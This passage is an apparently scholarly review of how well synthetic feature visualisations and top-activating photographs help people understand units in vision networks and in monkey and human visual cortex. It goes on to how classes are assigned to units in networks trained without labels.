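A second experiment, with 23 people, varied how many images they saw. Participants shown only one strongly activating image scored 65 ± 5% if it was synthetic and 73 ± 4% if it was a photograph. This condition is closest to the usual practice of printing one picture per unit. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, they scored 72 ± 4% for synthetic images and 91 ± 3% for photographs. People who knew about such networks did no better than beginners. In the first experiment, scores were similar for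 random units and for units that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as easy to interpret, so the published pictures are probably not an unusually flattering selection.

Borowski and colleagues justify testing both groups on photographs by saying that people want to know how units behave on natural images. This is reasonable, though it may seem unfair to the group that studied synthetic images while the other studied photographs. People can also pass the test with a wrong idea of the unit. Someone who has seen nine birds on branches will correctly choose a tenth, whether the unit responds to the bird or to the branch.

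### Covering part of a photograph

Synthetic images are supposed to be better than photographs at showing which feature a unit responds to. If the photographs that most activate a unit all show dogs' faces, the synthetic image might show that only the eyes matter. A viewer could then predict that hiding the eyes would lower the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether people can make such predictions.

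The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of it with a 90 by 90 pixel square, filled with the average colour of the area it hid. They measured the unit's activation with the square at every possible position and kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where the activation fell furthest and one with the square where it stayed highest. Participants saw both copies, along with nine reference images, and tried to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

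Fifty crowdworkers took each of five versions of the test. They were right 67 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references (the paper's abstract has 68%) and 60 ± 3% with no references. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% or 67%. Every kind of reference helped a little, and none helped significantly more than the others. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so inattentive crowdworkers can't explain the low scores.

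People could beat chance without references because some squares hide something obviously important. Always choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, regardless of the unit, scored 63%. People who saw synthetic images scored about four points higher than this rule, which they could have followed without the images. They also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs.

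A synthetic image is still causal evidence about a unit, but people apparently can't use it to predict how the unit will respond to a photograph. The test was also rather crude. The square had a fixed size, so it may have covered only part of what mattered, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. People did better when the difference in activation was large, and when the unit had an obvious preference, as with one that seemed to respond to yellow and black.

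### Nine networks and harder photographs

InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and newer networks might have had clearer units. A larger network can have a separate unit for each thing it represents, so fewer of its units need to be polysemantic. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the choice between two photographs on nine networks. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from a million labelled photographs to 400 million captioned ones. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and had about 30 people judge each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed attention checks.

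With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. Scores did not improve with more weights, more data or newer designs, and were slightly lower on the newest networks than on InceptionV1. All nine networks had learned from labels or captions as well as images, so the study provides little evidence about unlabelled training.

Photographs again helped people more than synthetic images did, on all seven networks where Zimmermann and colleagues tried both. They left synthetic images out for the two vision transformers because the existing method for them relied on adding a lot of noise, which amounted to a random search. For the other networks, they adjusted the search for each unit until the synthetic images activated it at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset, yet people still did worse with the synthetic images. People did better with the synthetic images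 for one network, a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, than with those for the others. Static has less effect on such a network, so the search is more likely to find visible shapes.

These tests all used photographs from the extreme ends of a unit's range. Scores dropped sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used less extreme photographs at both ends, even though the strong photograph, at the 99th percentile, still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet images do. On this harder test, scores with synthetic images were close to chance.

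This seems to be a problem for naming units, because a name should describe how a unit responds to all images, not just the top few. But the harder test may be unfair to units that respond to something rare. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs, so if a unit detected one class perfectly, every photograph of that class would rank well above the 99th percentile of its activations. Neither photograph in the harder test would show the class, so knowing the unit's correct name would help little. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the strongest activations don't form a separate group, because the activations tail off smoothly with no bump at the top. That is some evidence, although a smooth tail could hide a group as small as 0.1% of the photographs.

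### A program in place of the participants

Testing people is expensive, and the nine networks have many more units than anyone could test this way. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a program that rates how similar two images look and that its makers had tuned to match human judgements. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a new photograph q and a group of references E. The program computes the probability of a correct choice as

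$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(\alpha\,\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating photographs, E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating references, and α sets how quickly the probability moves away from 50% as the bracket grows. The average of p over 20 trials is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

With photographs as references, this score had a correlation of 0.98 with the human results across networks and 0.80 across single units. Noise in the human scores limits the second correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to predict the easiest and hardest units in two networks and tested 236 new people on them. The results matched the predictions for both groups of units.

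Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. The networks' average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1 scored highest, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower. When they trained a ResNet-50, its score jumped to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network starts with simple detectors for colours and plain shapes, and later replaces them with ones that are harder to describe.

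The formula also shows a weakness in the test. The two terms with E⁻ compare the new photographs only with the weakly activating references. Suppose the strongly activating references are so varied that both new photographs resemble them equally, while the weakly activating references all show corn, as does one of the new photographs. The terms with E⁺ cancel, and the terms with E⁻ lead the program to choose the photograph without corn confidently. This choice is correct but shows only that the unit doesn't respond to corn. Zimmermann and colleagues mention that people can solve the task this way too. The close match between human and machine scores can't rule this out, because people and the program could be using the same shortcut.

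### Ruling out the wrong answer

Researchers had seen hints that people used this shortcut. In 2020, three participants told Borowski and colleagues that the weakly activating images had been important for their decisions, and the researchers were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, noticed trials that people could solve just by seeing that the unit wasn't about monkeys.

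Colin and colleagues tried to block the shortcut by choosing weak references from the same ImageNet classes as the strong ones, or from closely related classes. If both groups show monkeys, "not a monkey" is no longer a useful clue. In three experiments with 481 people, they compared raw units with directions, which they found by breaking down a layer's activations into a small set of recurring patterns. On ResNet-50, participants scored 78.8% on raw units without the control and 76.2% with it, and 83.5% and 85.1% on directions. On the older network VGG16, with the control, participants scored 77.1% on raw units and 81.5% on directions. The shortcut seems to have made little difference to these averages, but after looking through the trials, Colin and colleagues judged that the control had only partly worked.

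Two years later, some of the same researchers measured the shortcut directly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated trials from the nine-network study on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which reveal almost nothing about what activates it. People should then have scored 50%, but 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32. Both results are clearly above chance, so people were partly ruling out the wrong answer, and this was easier for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

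The original study put ResNet-50 ahead of ViT-B/32, at 83% to 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses the ranking, with gains of 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 27 for ViT-B/32. But ResNet-50 could gain only 40 points above its baseline, while ViT-B/32 could gain about 46. As shares of the possible gain, the results are about equal, at 57.5% and roughly 57%. Because the ranking depends on the method of correction, the safer conclusion is that the test gave no good reason to rank one network above the other.

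The shortcut affects the comparison between synthetic images and photographs less. It could explain part of the ten-point gap in 2020, because weakly activating photographs are probably easier to match to a new photograph than weakly activating synthetic images are. The condition without references couldn't have shown this, because it removed both groups of references. But participants who saw a single strong image had no weak references to help them rule anything out. They still scored 65% with a synthetic image, which is above chance, and 73% with a photograph.

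### Pointing at a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks that people can't answer by eliminating a wrong option. In one, people see a new photograph and click where they think the feature is active. In the other, they describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

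The researchers compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B were trained with class labels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on captioned images. ViT-S is smaller than the others, so ViT-B is the fairer comparison for the four trained without class labels. In each network, they studied sparse autoencoder features from the last layer instead of raw units. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO and the nine photographs that activated it most, each with a heatmap showing where the feature was active.

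To score a click, Colin and colleagues make a heatmap of the new photograph and find what share p of its pixels have a lower value than the clicked one. They compare this with p_μ, the share of pixels below the heatmap's average value:

$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, \dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\, \dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If 60% of the pixels are below average, a click that beats 90% of them scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3/0.4, or 0.875. A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.75 − p_μ/2, where p_μ is the fraction of pixels below average. That is 0.45 in this example, and 0.35 for a more concentrated feature with 80% of the pixels below average. The scale therefore gives guesses about concentrated features scores that are a little too low.

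Each description was scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and small crops of the nine photographs around the places where the feature was most active. Agreement is the similarity in meaning between different people's descriptions of the same feature, as measured by a language model. The table gives the median score for each network, except for confidence, where it gives the average. Localisability is the click score multiplied by 100.

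| Network | Trained on | Localisability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

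The differences in plausibility are larger than they look, because scores ran only from 0.13 to 0.35. A description of some other feature would get about 0.19.

Neither task fully tests whether a name fits its feature. Colin and colleagues chose features that mattered for classifying the photograph participants clicked on, so participants had to locate a feature but never judge whether it was present. The plausibility task compares the words only with the photographs that activate the feature most, so it doesn't test what else the feature responds to.

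### Less agreement without labels

People agreed less about the features of DINOv2 and DINOv3 than about those of either network trained with labels. One person's description of a unit is therefore less dependable when the network was trained without labels, because the next person is more likely to see something else in the same pictures. The features tested may also have been relatively easy ones, because they were chosen for helping to tell named classes apart. Colin and colleagues trained a classifier on ImageNet labels on top of each network and picked the features that contributed most to its answers.

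Missing labels can't be the whole explanation, since CLIP and SigLIP learned from pictures paired with words and people agreed just as little about their features. Colin and colleagues found a better predictor in how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability across the six networks. DINOv3, whose training is partly designed to keep its features local, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2. Features also tended to be more understandable in networks whose broad similarity judgements matched people's, for instance on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Six networks are too few to separate these influences properly.

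The gap also depends on the heatmaps. When Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B fell to 73.8 and DINOv3 to 72.4. The difference between them shrank from more than six points to 1.4, and DINOv3 overtook ViT-S. DINOv2 was still far behind, at 64.9. The evidence that training without labels makes features harder to locate is therefore much stronger for DINOv2 than for DINOv3.

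People's confidence can also be misleading. They were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other network's, yet it came last for localisability and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Across the six networks, confidence was only weakly related to plausibility and agreement. One possible reason is that nine photographs of the same kind of object suggest an obvious name, even when the feature responds to something less obvious that they share. In the nine-network study, when people worked from synthetic images, their more confident answers were more often correct for at most two networks, whereas with photographs they were more often correct for nearly all of them. A researcher's confidence that a synthetic image shows a cat is therefore weak evidence that the unit responds to cats.

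It is uncertain how far the 2026 results apply to raw units. In the 2024 experiments, people found directions easier than raw units, by almost nine points on ResNet-50, which suggests that raw units in these networks would be harder still. However, Zimmermann and colleagues found no systematic advantage for sparse autoencoder features using their automatic score. The features are also less fixed than units. When Colin and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder from a different random start, only about half of DINOv3's features had a close match in the new set, compared with 80% for ViT-B. Leaving out the unmatched features hardly changed the scores, though.

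The study also can't show how much the synthetic images contributed, because every participant saw them together with the photographs and heatmaps. The closest evidence comes from the 2021 test with covered photographs, where people who saw a mixture of photographs and synthetic images did no better than those who saw only photographs.

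## Whether the image shows how a unit handles photographs

People who can't predict a unit's responses from its synthetic image may be misreading the image, or the image may raise the unit's activation in a way that photographs never do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for signs of the second possibility inside InceptionV1, without asking anyone to interpret the images.

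### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues chose output units, whose classes are known. An image made for a cat unit should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats, such as those that respond to paws or fur. They picked ten classes at random and made ten synthetic images for each with the Fourier search. They ran these images and ordinary photographs through the network, left out the photographs it misclassified, and compared the activations in every layer. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is 1 if a layer's activations fall in the same order for both images and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

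Any two images produce somewhat similar activations, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. They therefore rescaled it for each layer:

$$\text{score} = \frac{r_{\text{synthetic}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}}$$

Here r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, r_different is the average for photographs of different classes, and r_synthetic is the average between a synthetic image and photographs of its class. If these were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.32, the score would be 0.2. A score of 1 means the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as closely as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more closely than photographs of other classes do.

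The similarity score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. The late rise is only weak evidence that the image shows how the unit handles photographs, because a search that maximises an output unit has to produce the activations that feed that unit, however the earlier layers arrive at them.

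Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual picture would do badly on this check by recomputing the two baselines with photographs from other collections, including one that contained only things outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar activations than synthetic images and photographs did, except in the last few layers. Being mildly unusual therefore can't explain the synthetic images' low scores, though they may be much more unusual for the network than any of these photographs.

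The low scores in the earliest layers matter least, because two photographs of cats rarely have the same edges in the same places. In a few layers the two baselines were less than 0.01 apart, so Geirhos and colleagues left those layers out. The comparison also treats every position in the image separately, and the largest layer has 802,816 values. A picture covered in small cat faces could therefore score badly even if it activates the right channels, because most photographs have one cat near the middle. Low scores in the middle layers are more of a problem, since units there supposedly respond to parts of objects.

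Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images do not explain how networks process photographs. That conclusion is broad for evidence from ten classes, one network and one search method, but the evidence does count against the assumption that a recognisable picture must affect the network as a photograph would. A good score on the check wouldn't prove that the picture is accurate, either. They describe a network trained on photographs in which every cow stands on grass. If a unit responded only to the grass, its synthetic image could still show a cow on grass, and that image would pass the check but suggest the wrong name for the unit.

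This form of the check doesn't work for a hidden unit in a network trained without labels, because there is no class from which to choose the photographs. One could instead use the examples that activate the unit most strongly, but these may be misleading in other ways.

### Predicting a function from its extremes

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about whether the results of a perfect search would let anyone predict a unit's activation for another image. They assume that the search finds the images with the unit's highest and lowest possible activations and reports both values.

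One safe strategy is to always guess halfway between the lowest and highest activations. If they are 0 and 1, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The theorem shows that, in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

Two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1 illustrate the reason:

$$f(x) = x^{10}, \qquad g(x) = 1 - (1-x)^{10}$$

The functions f and g share the same extremes, since both rise steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. But f(0.5) is about 0.001 and g(0.5) is about 0.999. Anyone who knows only the extremes has to make the same guess for both functions, and any guess will be wrong by at least 0.499 for one of them. They can't tell whether the value is nearer the minimum or the maximum. The two functions differ by more than 0.5 across most of the range, from about x = 0.07 to x = 0.93.

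The proof uses a similar pair of functions made of straight segments. A large enough neural network can reproduce any such function exactly, so knowing that the function comes from a neural network doesn't help. The table shows which further assumptions would help.

| What one knows about the function | Can one predict its value? | Can one predict which extreme it is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
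| It is a neural network, even one trained to fit its data perfectly | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It always rises, or always falls | No | No |
| It is convex (it never bulges above a straight line between two of its points) | No | No |
| It is linear, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear, with one input | Yes | Yes |
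| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that no rule is reliable for every function of that kind. Convexity helps a little, because it rules out g and reduces the unavoidable error in the theorem from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the slope helps only if it is tight. A function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, with a slope never above 1, has to be a straight line. If the slope can reach 2, the value at the midpoint could be anything from 0 to 1.

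It may seem odd that linear functions fail, since a first-layer unit is linear before its curve and its best image is simply its weights. The difference lies in the limits on the pixels. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

$$p = 0.9\,x_1 + 0.1\,(1-x_2), \qquad q = 0.1\,x_1 + 0.9\,(1-x_2)$$

Units p and q both have an activation of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second black, and 0 when the colours are swapped. But for an all-white image, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, because p depends mostly on the first pixel being white and q on the second being black. If the search fixed the length of the image instead, as in 2009, the two units would have different best images. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty on the image could have the same benefit for linear functions.

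### Worst cases and ordinary units

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but synthetic images may still be useful for most units. For any function that a rule predicts correctly, there is another with the same extremes that the rule gets wrong. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training on photographs ever produces the second function. They correctly point out that a network could easily learn their counterexamples, but that doesn't make it likely that one will. The theorem also covers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which are static that no one will show the network.

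People can use synthetic images to choose correctly between two photographs more often than chance. Geirhos and colleagues think this is consistent with their argument, because those photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range and a person's assumptions can happen to suit the unit. They object that nobody knows in advance which units those assumptions will suit. This seems fair, and it means that the reliability of a synthetic image has to be measured for the kind of unit in question.

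The theorem also applies to top-activating examples, since two functions can share their five or ten highest peaks and behave differently elsewhere. It is therefore no reason to prefer photographs to synthetic images, but the layer check is, because real photographs are certain to activate the network the way photographs do.

If simple functions are easier to predict, units that behave more linearly should be easier for people to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 that people had already judged in the nine-network study. They started gradient ascent from photographs that strongly activated each unit and measured how sharply the gradient turned between steps, since a linear function's gradient never turns. Units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps tended to have higher human scores (correlation −0.36). But the straightness of the whole search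 path was almost uncorrelated with the scores (0.02), so Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

They also showed that someone can deliberately build a network whose synthetic images mislead while its behaviour on photographs stays almost the same.

They advise using synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and combining them with dataset examples. Defenders of the method had already recommended this combination. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

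### Showing synthetic images to real neurons

Neuroscientists have run the same kind of search on living cells. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network* (2019), Ponce, Xiao and colleagues recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of the visual system where some neurons respond to faces or bodies. They had no gradient to follow, so they used a genetic algorithm to search the codes of an image generator of the type that Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues had used on artificial networks in 2016.

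Each experiment began with 40 images of random grey textures. A monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while an electrode recorded how strongly the neuron or small group of neurons fired. The algorithm kept the ten codes whose images drew the strongest responses, made 30 new ones by mixing and mutating high-scoring codes, and repeated this for up to 250 generations.

The firing rate for synthetic images rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. Ponce and colleagues then compared the strongest response to any synthetic image with the strongest response to any natural one they had shown. The synthetic image produced a significantly stronger response in 24 experiments and the natural image in one, while the other 21 showed no significant difference. In that one experiment, the neuron responded best to pictures of one of the monkeys' caretakers wearing the laboratory's mask and gown.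 The result depends on which natural images they tried, since a larger collection might contain one that produces a stronger response.

Of 2,550 natural images tested on one neuron, half of the ten most effective showed the head and torso of a monkey. The neuron's synthetic images showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown area with dark spots. The resemblance to a monkey is easy to see once one knows about the photographs, but it isn't obvious otherwise.

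Ponce and colleagues also tested whether a synthetic image could predict responses to new photographs. They used the activations in one layer of AlexNet to measure similarity, and selected the ten photographs most like the synthetic image, ten of middling similarity and the ten least like it. In three monkeys, neurons tended to fire more for the more similar photographs, and most for the synthetic images. This is good evidence that the synthetic images contain information about how these neurons respond to photographs. But the experiment used a network to measure similarity, so it doesn't show that a person could extract the same information by looking.

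Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial network to predict the firing of neurons in V4, an intermediate visual area of the monkey brain. Activation maximisation could therefore run on the network, and the monkeys needed to see only the finished images. These images drove activity at the targeted recording sites beyond the levels that occur naturally. Bashivan and colleagues also tried to control whole groups of sites independently, with more success than earlier methods, though they say the control is not yet perfect. One of the researchers told MIT News, "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful". That seems right, and it means successful control is weak evidence of understanding.

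Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, applied the idea to people. They fitted a model that predicts fMRI responses (changes in blood flow that follow the activity of many neurons) from the activations of an image classifier. They made images for five brain regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded most to the images made for them, but the difference was significant for only three regions in one person and one in the other. In a second experiment, they showed four people images based on the brains of four others, and three regions responded significantly more to the images made for them.

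The comparison here was with images made for other regions, so it shows that the images were selective. Unlike the experiments on monkeys, it doesn't show that they worked better than photographs.

### What a strong response proves

An image that strongly activates a neuron must contain something the neuron responds to, so it can refute a proposed name. If a supposed face neuron responds as strongly to a picture with nothing face-like in it, "face neuron" is at best an incomplete description. The image doesn't show what the neuron contributes when the network processes ordinary photographs, which usually activate it far below its maximum.

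Suppose a neuron fires more the larger a face's eyes are. The image that activates it most might have eyes larger than any animal's, even though the neuron normally helps distinguish one ordinary face from another. Ponce and colleagues similarly suggest that their synthetic images may lie on scales of variation that extend beyond anything the animal would normally encounter.

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) gives an extreme example from a simulation. An optimised image raised the predicted response of the brain's fusiform face area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The researchers say this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. They compared the optimised image with only one photograph, so the factor of four is a rough guide at best.

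A strong response to one kind of image also doesn't show that other kinds wouldn't produce an equally strong one. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) describes searches that each used two image generators at once: the generator from the 2019 experiments, which tends to produce textures, and BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. For one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the first search ended with a brown curved surface and the second with a bird-like creature on grass. Both sets of images produced about the same firing rate. Someone who had seen only the second set might well have called this a bird site.

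Wang and Ponce argue that such pairs share a local feature, here a curved edge like the one along the bird's neck. They estimated which parts of each image mattered and compared the resulting maps. The maps had a median correlation of 0.13 for pairs from the same site, against 0.004 for pairs from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is a weak correlation, so some sites may respond to several unrelated things. The choice of generator also matters a lot in earlier visual areas. In the primary visual cortex, all ten searches with textures succeeded, while all ten with realistic objects failed.

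### Mapping what a unit tolerates

One remedy is to test images near the best one as well. Wang and Ponce started from the final BigGAN image and changed it gradually in 10 to 20 directions, recording the response at each step. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the directions that significantly changed the response gave a bell-shaped curve, with the response falling on both sides of a peak, and 12% gave a steady ramp. After weaker searches, the figures were 25% and 36%. A ramp suggests that the search stopped before reaching a peak, so its final image may not show what the neuron responds to most.

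A unit's tolerance for changes to an image may also differ between images near its peak response and ordinary photographs. In the 2019 experiments, Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated images and found that a neuron's order of preference among them was less stable for synthetic images than for natural ones.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, search directly for the changes that a unit tolerates. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts with a reference image x*, which can be the unit's best synthetic image or a photograph that activates it strongly. It then looks for images x that satisfy two aims as well as possible:

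$$\text{maximise } \|A(x) - A(x^*)\| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimise } |a(x) - a(x^*)|$$

Here a is the unit's activation, and A is either the pixels or the activations of a chosen earlier layer. The first aim is to make the new image as different as possible from the reference, and the second is to keep the unit's response the same. An evolutionary algorithm favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both aims. It needs no gradient, so it could in principle be used on living neurons.

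Tausani and colleagues applied the method to 77 output units of a ResNet50 trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. When they stretched the pixels, the new images were at an average distance of 271 from the reference, out of a possible 388 for images of this size. The typical pixel value had therefore changed by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The units' activations fell by 34% on average. They call this drop minor, which understates it, but the most extreme rotations, shifts and changes of size altered the pixels less and reduced the activation much more.

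The image changed in different ways depending on which layer the search stretched. For a "cup" unit, stretching the pixels mainly altered brightness and contrast, stretching a middle layer altered texture and colour, and stretching a late layer altered the viewpoint or the number of objects. These descriptions are approximate, but a simple classifier could usually identify the stretched layer from an image.

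The method still relies on an image generator, so it can find only variations that the generator can produce. Tausani and colleagues have not yet tried it on a living brain, but it worked in simulations where they could observe only a small fraction of a layer's units.

They also asked 25 people to sort images into 12 classes. People recognised the best synthetic images from the specially trained ResNet50 about as well as they recognised photographs. But when the search started from photographs and stretched later layers, people recognised the results less often, even though the search had tried to keep the unit's activation unchanged. The synthetic images alone would not have shown this difference between what the network's output units respond to and what people see. For an ordinary ResNet50 the trend was the opposite, as stretching the pixels gave less recognisable images than stretching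 a late layer.

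## Attaching classes to units after unlabelled training

A unit in a network trained without labels can be named only after training, when someone runs labelled examples through the network and uses some rule to pick a class for the unit. Two reasonable rules can give the same unit different names.

### Why training leaves the units unnamed

Suppose an autoencoder has three code units, which respond mostly to 3s, 5s and 8s. Swap the first two, so that each takes its incoming and outgoing weights with it to its new position. The next layer receives a sum over the units,

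$$\sum_k v_k\, \mathrm{sigmoid}(w_k \cdot x + b_k)$$

and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The network therefore produces the same output as before for every image, with the same error. A sparsity penalty that treats all the units alike doesn't change either. Nothing in the training objective favours one order over another, so the random starting weights decide which unit ends up where. Three units have 6 possible orders, and 100 units have about 10¹⁵⁸.

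Labels determine which class each output unit of a classifier represents. If the fourth output is supposed to be high for every image labelled "3", swapping it with the sixth makes the error much larger. In a network trained without labels, unit 7 might respond to 3s after one training run, but after the next, it might be unit 52 or no unit at all.

### Two ways of assigning classes

Suppose someone runs 300 labelled digits through the network and notes which of the three units, A, B or C, is most active for each image. Each unit is most active for 100 images, and the table shows how many of those images belong to each class.

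| Most active unit | Images of a 3 | Images of a 5 | Images of an 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 80 |

Majority assignment names each unit after the most common class in its row, so A and B both become "3" units and C becomes the "8" unit. Classifying the images by these names gives 70 + 60 + 80 = 210 correct answers out of 300, or 70%. But no unit is named "5", so every image of a 5 is misclassified.

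One-to-one matching requires each unit to have a different class. If N_{k,c} is the number of images of class c for which unit k was most active, and π(k) is the class given to unit k, the best matching is the one that achieves

$$\max_\pi \sum_k N_{k,\pi(k)}$$

The best of the six possible matchings assigns "3" to A, "5" to B and "8" to C. It labels 70 + 30 + 80 = 180 images correctly, or 60%. Ten units would have 3,628,800 possible matchings, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

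Majority assignment scores higher but isn't necessarily the better rule, because it leaves out a class. One-to-one matching includes that class by assigning B to "5", even though B's images include twice as many 3s as 5s. That name has some justification, since the sample has 135 images of a 3 and only 55 of a 5. B was most active for 44% of the 3s and 55% of the 5s, so a rule that compares rates within each class would also assign it to "5". B's name therefore depends on how many examples of each class happened to be in the labelled sample.

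A high score under majority assignment is also easier to get with more units. If every image had its own unit, each unit would be named after its image's class, and the score would be 100% whatever the network had learned. The names therefore need to be tested on images that weren't used to choose them.

### Digits in a spiking network

Diehl and Cook (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, named units this way in a network built to resemble the brain more closely than most, with units that send brief pulses, or spikes, instead of continuous numbers. Each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit has an input neuron that fires at random, but more often when the pixel is brighter. The input neurons all connect to a layer of learning neurons.

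When a learning neuron fires, its connections from recently active pixels get stronger and its connections from inactive ones get weaker. Its inhibitory partner then suppresses all the other learning neurons, so only a few respond to any one image. Each spike also raises the neuron's threshold for a while, which stops a few neurons from dominating. The neurons' weights end up looking like typical digits when laid out in a 28 by 28 grid, and as with any first layer, they can be viewed directly without a search.

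Diehl and Cook used labels only after training. They switched learning off, ran the 60,000 labelled training images through the network once, and assigned each neuron the class it responded to most strongly on average. To classify a new digit, they averaged the firing of the neurons assigned to each class and chose the class with the highest average. Accuracy on the 10,000 separate test images was 82.9% with 100 neurons, 87.0% with 400, 91.9% with 1,600 and 95.0% with 6,400. Matching each class to a single neuron would have made no sense here, because it would have used only ten neurons.

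Diehl and Cook write that their approach needs "only a few labels to assign neurons to classes", but they didn't test how few. The number can't be very small for the largest network, which produces only about 17 spikes per image. With 100 labelled images, it would produce about 1,700 spikes, so at least 4,700 of its 6,400 neurons would stay silent and get no class. Even if no neuron fired twice, it would take nearly 380 labelled images for all of them to fire. The remark is more plausible for the network of 100 neurons. Every image produces at least five spikes in that network, so 100 labelled images would give each neuron an average of five or more.

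### A ten-way code for digits

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, used a different method to learn digit classes without labels. They began with a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator to turn random numbers into images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. They added a code with ten equally likely values to the generator's random input, and trained a recogniser with ten output units to identify the code's value from the generated image. The objective rewards the mutual information between code and image, which measures how much the image reveals about the code. Its maximum for ten equally likely values is ln 10, or about 2.30, and training on MNIST reached this quickly.

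Each value of the code came to produce mostly one digit. After Chen and colleagues matched each value to a digit, the recogniser could classify digits with a 5% error rate. They rearranged the columns of their figure by hand to put the digits in order, and they note in the caption that the code is "inherently unordered".

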